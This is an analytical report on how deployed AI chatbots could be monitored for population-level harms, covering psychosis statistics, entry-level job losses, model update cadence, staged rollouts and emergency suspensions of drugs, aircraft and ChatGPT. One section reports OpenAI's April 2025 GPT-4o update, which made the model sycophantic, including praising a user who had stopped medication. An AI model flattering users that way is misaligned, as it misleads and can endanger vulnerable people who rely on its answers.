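Psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality through delusions or hallucinations, shows how many users a study needs. This example assumes that 30 in every 100,000 people are hospitalized with psychosis each year, and that a chatbot raises this rate by 10% among its users. By chance alone, a yearly count of rare events typically differs from the expected number by about the square root of that number, and it stays within twice that distance about 95% of the time.

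| Users | Admissions expected without the chatbot | Range that chance would explain | Admissions with a 10% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 | 19–41 | 33 |
| 1 million | 300 | 266–334 | 330 |
| 10 million | 3,000 | 2,893–3,107 | 3,300 |

Chance could explain the 30 extra admissions among one million users, but it is not a plausible explanation for the 300 extra among ten million, which is more than five times the square root of the expected number. A study would need about 2.7 million users to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise within a year, if investigators already knew the normal rate exactly. If they had to measure that rate in a comparison group, they would need about 5.5 million people in each group. Larger effects are much easier to detect. For example, a chatbot that doubled the risk would stand out among only 100,000 users.

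The 300 extra admissions could still have another cause. Psychosis often begins in early adulthood, and chatbot users tend to be young. Suppose the yearly rate is 60 per 100,000 among people under 35 and 20 among everyone else. If a quarter of the population is under 35, the overall rate is 30. If 32.5% of the chatbot's users are under 35, their rate is 33, which accounts for the 10% rise even if the chatbot has no effect. Investigators can correct for age because they know it, but they probably won't know who was lonely, using cannabis or sleeping badly before the first conversation. A larger study would only estimate the same biased figure more precisely.

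If the rise were real, the chatbot would account for one in eleven of the users' admissions, far too small a share to prove that it caused any one person's admission. But ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and at these assumed rates a 10% rise among them would mean 24,000 extra admissions a year.

### What developers can count

Developers know more than anyone else about how people use chatbots, and they have built tools to study conversations without staff reading them. Anthropic described one, Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size. Anthropic has regularly published figures on the kinds of work people do with its Claude models, including how often they hand over a task completely.

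*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied automatic classifiers to more than three million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content, and the heaviest users were more likely to report signs of dependence. This kind of survey can't show whether heavy use makes people dependent or dependent people use the chatbot more.

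In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of mental-health emergencies among ChatGPT users. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% showed signs of suicidal thinking or planning, and 0.15% showed signs of emotional dependence. The Decoder calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, this comes to about 560,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for each of the others. OpenAI called its figures rough estimates and said the categories overlap.

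These figures have a denominator, which incident reports lack, but they don't measure harm caused by ChatGPT. Roughly one person in 300 worldwide lives with schizophrenia, so a service with hundreds of millions of users will have many conversations with people who are psychotic for unrelated reasons. Classification errors also matter because the condition is rare. If the classifier wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, about 400,000 of the 560,000 would be mistakes. The figures also cover one week at a time and don't show whether those users later recovered, got worse or needed hospital care.

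OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also reported that work with more than 170 mental-health experts had cut responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%. This figure measures the chatbot's answers, and learning whether users were better off would require following them after the conversation.

### Trials of chatbot use

Random assignment removes confounding. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports in full the largest trial so far, which is part of the same OpenAI and MIT project. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT in a randomly assigned mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and had a randomly assigned type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They answered questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic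 use.

The voice versions of the chatbot at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce dependence. Across all nine groups, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable.

The last result has attracted the most attention but is the weakest. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot, but participants decided how long to spend with it, so the link with heavy use could reflect who chose to use it heavily, as in a survey. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare versions but cannot show whether people would have been less lonely with none. In 2018 economists addressed a similar question by paying randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts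 for four weeks, and found a small improvement in well-being. An equivalent trial for chatbots is feasible, at least while people are willing to give them up.

Trials suit outcomes that most people have to some degree, such as loneliness. At the rate in the example, the expected number of psychosis admissions among 981 people over four weeks is about 0.02. Evidence on rare and serious outcomes has to come from medical records.

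### Health records and surveys

The most systematic search of medical records so far is *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), which covers notes written at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026 about patients receiving mental-health care. The team searched for AI-related words, kept only patients diagnosed with psychosis, and read the remaining notes. Of 215,712 patients, 73 met the criteria. For 28 of these, or 0.013% of all the patients, the notes described chatbot use that had made psychotic symptoms worse. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot, and 17 had used one harmlessly, for instance to look up recipes.

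Of the 28 users whose symptoms had worsened, 17 (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 users whose chatbot use was harmless. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and triggered symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. They conclude that people in the early phase of psychosis may be especially vulnerable.

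The count of 28 depends on what doctors wrote down. Most psychiatrists don't routinely ask about chatbots, so the true number could be much higher. They may also ask more often when a young patient first becomes ill and they are looking for a reason, which would produce the same pattern even if first episodes carried no special risk. Twenty-four of the 28 interactions (86%) came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That model was known to flatter users, but chatbot use and press coverage of "AI psychosis" were also growing quickly, and press coverage prompts more reports, as it does with drugs. Bergson and colleagues say their design can't establish cause.

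They also say that their 0.013% agrees with OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. The agreement means little because their figure is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of all users in one week and of all messages. Neither study has a figure for how many psychotic patients had used a chatbot without any effect, which is needed to calculate a risk.

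*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that individual case reports can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but cannot establish that they do. For example, *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with delusions of grandeur whose phone contained thousands of messages to a chatbot, some suggesting that she had supernatural powers. The conversations began three months before she reached hospital, but she also arrived with a fever after a week of cold symptoms and total insomnia, so doctors had to look for a physical cause too.

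Surveys can at least show how many people are exposed. Aquilina cites one in which a quarter of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 said they had used chatbots for mental-health support. These teenagers are probably more distressed than the rest, because distress is the reason for seeking support. Surveying the same people every few months would be more useful, since it could show whether distress or chatbot use came first.

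### The dispute over young workers' jobs

Some diffuse harms fall on people who may never have used the product. One is the loss of entry-level jobs. Researchers have studied it with far larger datasets than anyone has for psychosis, but they still disagree about the cause.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, and ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Older workers showed no such gap, and there was no sign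 of widespread job losses across the economy. The change would not have been visible in a national total, because workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the sample.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, blame most of the decline in entry-level hiring on remote work, which spread shortly before generative AI and in largely the same occupations. Young workers are harder to supervise and train from a distance, so employers may prefer experienced staff. Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank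 sharply, often to a level that chance could explain.

The two factors are hard to separate because their correlation across occupations is 0.77. Software developers rank high on both and electricians low on both, so telling the factors apart depends on occupations where they diverge. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a newsletter article about the research, gives lawyers and receptionists as examples. Junior hiring fell more among lawyers, whose work moves home more easily. According to the article, the junior share of new hires was also already about five points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out, so AI can't have caused that part of the decline.

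Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the rival explanation, remote work, with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of it. Without adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for remote work reduced the gap only to 15.2 points. Adjusting for education had a much larger effect, and with interest rates, education and remote work all included, the gap was 8 points and no longer statistically significant. The education adjustment is hard to interpret because it removes a false effect if graduates' job prospects worsened for an unrelated reason, but removes part of the real effect if AI mainly replaces the work that new graduates do.

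The two studies also measure different things. One counts young people employed by ADP's clients up to mid-2026. The other measures the junior share of hiring up to 2025, which can fall simply because firms recruit more senior staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have other evidence that AI plays a role. The gap kept widening after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to replace tasks rather than to help with them. But they also found some differences between exposed and less exposed occupations before ChatGPT was released, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

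Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, also doubts the remote-work explanation. He told Fortune (2026) that the study had only indirect measures of remote work and even weaker ones of AI use, and that employers mostly use AI as an excuse for cuts they already wanted. Lambert and Schindler partly answered his first point by checking which firms had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022, and found similar effects. Neither team knew which employers had adopted AI, and both relied on scores for how easily AI could do an occupation's tasks.

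Lambert and Schindler think better management of remote staff could repair the damage they found, whereas a decline caused by AI would call for more drastic measures. On current evidence, AI probably contributed to the gap, but it could account for anything from a small part to most of it, and a regulator would have little basis for restricting a particular model.

### What an AI Sentinel would need

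A March report by NIST (2026) on monitoring AI systems after release, based on three expert workshops and a literature review, found repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. According to the news brief *NIST Maps the Hard Parts of Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* (2026), the report's six areas of monitoring include security, how well a system works, and large-scale effects on society. The societal effects are especially difficult to monitor, according to a summary by the consultancy iason, because good measures are hard to define and the consequences of widely used models are hard to follow. The report lists gaps and open questions but does not propose a system like Sentinel.

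Such a system would first need to know who used which model, when and how much. Sentinel has 25 billion pharmacy records, and AI has no equivalent. Developers' logs could supply much of the information for hosted chatbots, but people use several chatbots, often on free accounts under a nickname, and nobody has usage records for open-weight models run on private computers. Doctors could collect some of the missing information by asking about chatbots as they ask about alcohol. Bergson and colleagues recommend this for psychiatric appointments, and it would take little effort.

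The system would then have to link use to outcomes. This is much harder for AI than for drugs, because each of Sentinel's insurers pays for both a patient's pills and their hospital stays, and so can run the analysis on its own records. With a chatbot, the developer has the usage records and the hospital has the medical ones, so somebody has to establish which records belong to the same person. Sentinel's method of sending a program to each partner doesn't solve this. A neutral body could match coded versions of phone numbers or email addresses, or use cryptographic methods that let two organisations compute a joint result without showing each other their records.

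Linking records also detects only harms that leave a record. Psychosis, suicide attempts and poisonings usually lead to a hospital bill. Loneliness, dependence and bad decisions don't, so the system would also need to survey the same people regularly. Finding unfair rejections of job applicants would require comparing employers' decisions, so the relevant exposure is the employer's use of the model.

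Finally, these studies need a comparison group. As chatbots spread, non-users become fewer and less typical, and many will be much older than users. The GLP-1 study avoided a similar problem by comparing two drugs given to similar patients. Investigators could likewise compare users of different chatbots, which would show whether one was worse than another but not whether all of them were harmful. Developers could create a better comparison by giving a new feature to a random half of their users a few months before the rest. Many software companies already test new features on randomly chosen users, usually to see whether people click more or stay longer. They could also track health outcomes if their user data were linked to health data.

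### The privacy objection

The strongest objection to an AI Sentinel is that it could become a tool for watching people at their most vulnerable. A prescription record reveals a diagnosis, but a chatbot conversation may reveal an affair, a crime or a plan to leave a violent partner. Sentinel reuses bills that insurers need anyway and leaves them where they are. An AI version would link chatbot conversations to medical records, which are currently separate, and hackers, police or a future government might exploit that link. Even without such misuse, some people would stop confiding in anyone if they believed their conversations might end up beside their medical records, and those most in need of help might stop first.

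To produce its October figures, OpenAI already had to use software to look for signs of mental illness in users' messages. Part of the intrusion that a population study would involve therefore already exists, but the public doesn't learn what happened to those users. This is a reason for strict limits on the company as well as on a regulator, but it doesn't justify adding hospital records without users' permission.

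Much of the work doesn't require the conversations. To find out whether a chatbot's users are admitted to hospital more often, investigators need only the months and hours of use, the model version and the dates of admission. These data are still sensitive, since daily use of a companion app suggests something about a person, but they reveal far less than a transcript. The results could leave out groups so small that a reader might identify their members, and the body that matches the records could delete the link after each analysis.

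Asking users for consent would answer most of the objection but shrink the study. If one user in twenty agreed, a chatbot would need 110 million users, which only the most popular services have, to supply the 5.5 million in the example. People who are becoming paranoid are also unlikely to sign up. Using records without individual consent, as Vanderbilt's ethics board allowed for the medical notes, would make the data more complete, but it is easier to defend within one hospital than across a hospital and a technology company.

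At the next stage, investigators need chat logs to find out why a chatbot's users are falling ill more often. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that include them for this reason. Such a study needs dozens or hundreds of people rather than millions, and patients who have recovered can decide for themselves whether to share their logs.

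## Model updates and the time evidence needs

A study that follows people for six months relies on the product staying the same throughout. That holds for a drug like Ocaliva, but users of a hosted chatbot may get a different model within weeks, sometimes without notice. Evidence about one version protects people only if it arrives while that version, or another with the same fault, is still in use.

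### How long a version lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of language models' ability and has measured how long each leading model keeps its lead. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it, and June 2026, 17 models took the lead in turn and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The FDA issued its first warning about Ocaliva some 70 weeks after approving it, long enough for ten models in a row to lead for seven weeks each.

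A model spends seven weeks in the lead, but usually stays on sale for a year or more after losing it. Epoch counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, and says several leads would be somewhat longer if it counted only statistically significant rises. The dates below come from Epoch's table, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and endoflife.date, a community-run tracker.

| Model | Release | End of standard access | Time in service |
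|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | October 2026 | 43 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | January 2027 | 14 months |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | March 2026 | August 2026 | 5 months |

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews. These schedules apply to developers who pay for access and choose a model by name. Most chatbot app users get the company's default model, which can change much sooner. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks after that.

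A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch in ChatGPT. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, analysed 143 changelogs that five developers published between October 2023 and January 2025. According to *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, for instance by adding features or reaching new platforms, and 4.8% focused on safety. The first figure is the researchers' judgement of potential risk and does not show that the updates did harm. But it suggests that an incident report needs the date as well as the model's name.

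### Thirty-five reports in seven weeks

Suppose a harm affects 1 in 100,000 users a week, and ten million people use one version of a model for seven weeks. That gives 100 cases a week, or 700 in all. If people report 5% of them, close to the typical rate for drug reactions, the regulator receives 35 reports. A product with fewer users would give much weaker evidence.

| Users | Cases in seven weeks | Reports at 5% | Average wait for a third report |
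|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 700 | 35 | 4 days |
| 1 million | 70 | 3.5 | 6 weeks |
| 100,000 | 7 | 0.35 | 60 weeks |

A drug safety signal usually requires at least three reports. A popular chatbot could collect that many within days, but a specialised product with 100,000 users would probably change models several times before it did. Its deployer might learn more from reports about other products built on the same model, if someone collected them in one place.

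The 35 reports also have to stand out from reports of the same event with other causes. If the event happens to 10 in 100,000 users a week anyway, the regulator would expect 350 reports in seven weeks without any fault, and chance alone could move that number by about 37, so an extra 35 would be easy to miss. Having many users therefore reveals a sudden harm quickly when it is unusual, such as a chatbot starting to recommend a poisonous dose, but less reliably when it resembles events that are already common.

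A harm that takes six months of use to develop produces no cases within seven weeks, however many users there are. If each version lasts seven weeks, people who began when the first was released will be using the fourth when they fall ill. They would name the fourth in their reports, and comparing versions would wrongly suggest that it had introduced the fault. Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that harms such as emotional dependency build up over months of interaction and so escape fixed tests of a model's answers before release. Monitoring each version for only a few weeks would miss them for the same reason.

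### Four days to a rollback

The best-known case of quick correction involved an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. CNN reported that ChatGPT told a user who had stopped taking medication that it was proud of them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

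OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of users given the new version with those of users on the old one. Users who tried the update seemed to like it, but the test relied partly on the same kind of approval that had helped cause the sycophancy, so it was poorly suited to detecting the problem. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

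OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, four days after the rollout began, it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback followed what VentureBeat (2025) called widespread reports from users. OpenAI had not announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle.

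The rollback was fast partly because anyone could see the flattery in a single conversation and post a screenshot, and because the earlier version was still available. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, so a harm that struck 1 in 100,000 of them each week would have reached almost 3,000 people in four days. OpenAI published no figures on harm to users.

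The episode may also make user reports look more effective than they are. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April. Users reacted to a sudden change. They might have complained less about a model that had been equally sycophantic from its first day, because they would have had nothing to compare it with.

### A month to find a routing error

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a fault that took the company a long time to find. On 5 August 2025, an error began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers made the problem far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September,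 30 days after the error began, and took another 12 days to finish applying it to its own platform.

Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. Two other bugs appeared in late August, so symptoms differed between users and seemed random. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Slightly worse medical or legal advice could go unnoticed in much the same way, except that many users would not recognise it as worse.

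The model itself had not changed, so two incident reports could have named the same version of Sonnet 4 when only one of the users had reached a faulty server. To connect such reports with their causes, the logs that Ezell and colleagues propose would also need to record which server produced each answer.

### How medicine, aviation and car safety handle change

A medical device manufacturer must ordinarily make a new submission to the FDA before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it expects to update the device's software, it can include a predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022, in its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the company will make and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without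 a new submission. For example, the maker of software that finds fractures on X-rays could retrain it on images from new scanners, provided the new version passed the agreed accuracy test. Changes outside the plan need the usual review.

These plans cover testing before an update better than what happens afterwards. Williams and Scurrell cite a 2026 study that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

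In aviation, a type certificate records an aircraft's approved design. A change to that design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Every other change is major and needs supporting data that the FAA has approved. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to examine nearly the whole design again, the manufacturer must apply for a new certificate.

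This system relies on whoever describes the change to do so accurately. Boeing got the 737 MAX approved as an amendment to a 1967 certificate. The aircraft had new flight-control software that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move the tail's control surface in one step from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but the safety analysis that many FAA engineers relied on still gave the lower figure. The software contributed to both later crashes.

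Cars resemble chatbots in that manufacturers can now repair them over the internet. American law still treats the repair of a safety defect as a recall, with a public notice, even if the owner only has to accept a download. In October 2021 NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not filed a recall when it sent cars an update to help its Autopilot driver-assistance system detect emergency vehicles. Tesla filed a recall in December 2023 for about two million cars and sent them software with more warnings to keep drivers attentive. Four months later NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the remedy worked, because updated cars had continued to crash. The recall had given the agency the date and description of the change, which it needed to compare crashes before and after. When a developer changes a chatbot's behaviour without announcing it, outsiders lack the information they need to make a similar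 comparison.

### Pooling versions and keeping the old ones

If each version is in use too briefly to provide enough evidence on its own, investigators can pool the evidence from several. Suppose each version normally gets 20 reports of some event, and a fault shared by four versions adds five to each. No single version stands out, because chance often moves a count of 20 by four or five. Together the four have 100 reports instead of the normal 80, and that difference of 20 is more than twice the usual random variation of about nine.

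But pooling makes a fault harder to detect when only one version has it. If that version attracts 30 reports instead of the expected 20, the excess stands out when the version is analyzed alone, but a pooled total of 90 against an expected 80 looks like chance. Investigators therefore need both analyses, although running both produces more false alarms. The FDA set a precedent for pooling when it combined trials from across the GLP-1 class of drugs.

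Grouping AI versions is harder than grouping drugs. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three faults from March and April 2026 in its coding tool, Claude Code, and two related products. All three came from the software around the models. Two affected both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the third also affected Opus 4.7, while developers who used the same models directly noticed nothing. Pooling by model would have mixed sound and faulty answers. Grouping by product would have worked better here, but a fault from training would call for grouping by model, so each record needs both labels.

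Investigating slow harms also requires access to models that are no longer on sale. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones and acknowledges that researchers can then no longer use them for comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but this option suits large customers better than coroners or universities. The last dated GPT-4o versions are due to leave OpenAI's standard service on 14 January 2027, while lawsuits over conversations with that model could last for years.

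A regulator could require developers to keep each widely used version of a model for, say, five years and run it for approved investigators on request. Storing a model costs far less than serving it to the public, and investigators would need to run it only occasionally. Developers would also have to keep the system instructions, filters and server settings, since the weights alone would not have reproduced any of Anthropic's faults in 2025 or 2026.

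### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from common faults. If a fault affects one user in 100 each week, a stage with 100,000 users, or 1% of ten million, would produce 1,000 cases a week. The rarer harm in the earlier example would produce only one case a week in the same stage and, at 5% reporting, one report every 20 weeks. Unless the developer can find cases in its own logs, it therefore learns almost nothing about harms that rare from two weeks without reports.

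A staged rollout must also measure the right thing. OpenAI tried the sycophantic update on a small group, and Anthropic deployed changes to small groups first in 2025, yet faults at both companies still reached the public. For any change to Claude Code that might make it less capable, Anthropic has since promised a gradual rollout and a "soak period", in which the change runs for a while before wider release. OpenAI plans to let volunteers try some updates early. Volunteers can describe problems well, but they differ from other users and know they are testing something, so random selection gives a fairer comparison.

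To detect slow harms, a developer could keep a random group of users on the old version. Suppose 500,000 of ten million users kept it for six months, and a serious event such as a mental-health crisis normally happens to one user in 1,000 in that time. The group would have about 500 cases, enough to detect a rate one-fifth higher among everyone else, if the developer could learn of the events. The other users would receive several updates in those months, so the comparison would show whether the updates together had raised the rate, but not which one was responsible. The old version might also be less safe, so the developer would need to end the comparison early if the newer versions proved clearly better.

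A developer of an open-weight model can't return to an earlier release stage once it has published the weights. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps of increasing size between February and November 2019 and reported no strong evidence of misuse along the way. That result for one model was only weak evidence about the larger one released next.

### Re-testing in proportion to the change

The Future Society wants full risk assessments for updates that expand a model's capabilities, add features or extend it to new platforms. Minor improvements could have a simplified assessment or none, and regulators would encourage safety fixes. If each of its 143 changelogs counts as one update and 61.1% of them needed a full assessment, the five developers would have completed about 87 in 16 months, or roughly one a month each. Developers could run automated tests and red-teaming at that rate, but they would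 have to reserve trials like Hong and colleagues' eight weeks of laboratory work for the largest changes.

A greater difficulty is that a small change to an AI system can have a large effect. OpenAI had expected its sycophantic update to be subtle. One of the Claude Code faults came from a two-sentence instruction telling the model to keep its answers short. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without finding a problem. Broader testing after release found a 3% drop in performance on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after introducing it. Aviation's rule, which sorts changes by their effect, fits AI better than a rule based on the type of update, but the developer often can't predict the effect. It would have to run the same broad tests on every update and use the measured difference in behaviour to decide how much further testing is necessary.

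A change control plan could turn this into an obligation. For routine personality updates, a developer might commit in advance to a maximum sycophancy score, a first release to randomly chosen users, and a level of complaints at which it would restore the old version. The FDA's plans keep a device within its intended use. A general-purpose model has no intended use in that sense, so an AI plan would have to limit the model's behaviour instead.

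Device makers accept these plans because the plans spare them repeated submissions to the FDA. American AI developers can update a model without asking anyone, so a plan would currently have no such benefit for them. A law could give them a reason to write one by requiring them to notify a regulator and wait before each significant update, while exempting updates made under an approved plan.

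## Emergency suspensions and the evidence behind them

An emergency suspension is an order that stops sale or use of a product immediately, before a full investigation. The regulator has to give grounds for the order, often within hours and with most of the evidence missing. A developer, by contrast, can restore an earlier version of its own model whenever it likes, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Regulators of drugs, aircraft and personal data have issued emergency suspensions on very different amounts of evidence.

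### A drug power used once

Removing a drug against its manufacturer's wishes is normally slow in the United States, because the FDA must first offer the company a hearing. Since 1962, the law has let the secretary of health suspend a drug's approval at once and offer the hearing afterwards if the secretary finds that the drug is an "imminent hazard to the public health". The secretary cannot delegate this decision to the FDA. Under FDA rules, a hazard can be imminent before it has injured anyone.

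The only well-documented emergency suspension of an approved drug came in July 1977. Phenformin, a diabetes treatment, could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it. Estimated deaths ranged from roughly 50 to 700 a year, and the secretary, Joseph Califano, acted without waiting for a better figure. He considered how severe and how likely the harm was while ordinary proceedings continued, whether those proceedings would probably end in withdrawal anyway, what would happen to patients who had to stop the drug, and whether a milder step would be enough. He gave doctors 90 days to move patients to other treatments. A group of doctors sued, but a federal judge refused to block the order.

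Emergency suspensions are rarely needed because companies usually comply when the FDA asks them to stop selling a drug, as Intercept did with Ocaliva. They comply because they will want the agency's approval again. In July 2025 the FDA asked Sarepta Therapeutics to stop shipping a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease after patients had died of liver failure. Sarepta refused, then agreed three days later.

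### Grounding the 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The following month, the FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond if the aircraft pushed its own nose down. In December, its analysts estimated that, without a repair, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

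| March 2019 | Regulators' decisions |
|---|---|
| 10 | The Ethiopian aircraft crashes |
| 11 | China and then Indonesia ground the MAX; the FAA tells other countries it is still airworthy |
| 12 | Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union ground it; the FAA sees no basis for doing so |
| 13 | Canada grounds it, followed by the United States |

China grounded the 737 MAX within about a day of the second crash, before anyone had read the flight recorders. Its regulator pointed out that two nearly new aircraft of the same model had crashed soon after take-off. This was strong evidence that the MAX was less safe than the previous generation of 737, which had a fatal crash roughly once in five million flights. If the MAX had been equally safe, the chance of two or more fatal crashes in the perhaps 650,000 flights it had made would have been under 1%.

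The FAA wanted data linking the two accidents. On 13 March it received refined satellite tracking of the flight path and a part from the wreckage that showed how the tail had been set. Its order still cited only similarities that justified investigating a possible shared cause. The agency therefore acted well short of proof, but it required more evidence than China did.

Boeing had some of the evidence the FAA lacked. A congressional investigation found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react when the flight-control software activated by mistake in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. It also knew from 2017 that an alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on much of the fleet, but told the agency only after the first crash. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that its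 employees had deceived the FAA about the software. A regulator that waits for technical proof depends on the manufacturer to disclose what it knows, whereas China needed only public facts to ground the plane.

No MAX crashed during the three days that the FAA waited. The delay of four and a half months after the Lion Air crash, when the agency had an alarming estimate but only one accident, did more harm. The FAA lifted the grounding order in November 2020, after 20 months, once Boeing had changed the software to compare two sensors and the agency had required new pilot training. Europe followed in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume MAX passenger flights until 2023.

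### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The first emergency order against a widely used chatbot relied on privacy law. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, told OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. The Garante said OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, gave out false information about individuals and did not check users' ages. It also cited a breach ten days earlier that had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The Garante could act on suspected breaches of the law without showing that anyone had been injured.

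OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. In mid-April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used data, let people object to that use, change its legal justification for it, and add an age check, with later deadlines for a more reliable one. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

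In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries to estimate the effect of Italy's ChatGPT suspension. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while Italians turned to tools that bypass national blocks. The suspension therefore did less lasting damage than the initial drop suggested, but it also kept out fewer people than the Garante intended.

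The Garante issued a similar order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025. The order could restrict DeepSeek's chatbot, but Italians could still download and run the company's open-weight models.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters that blocked cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened civil and criminal penalties and set no end date, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

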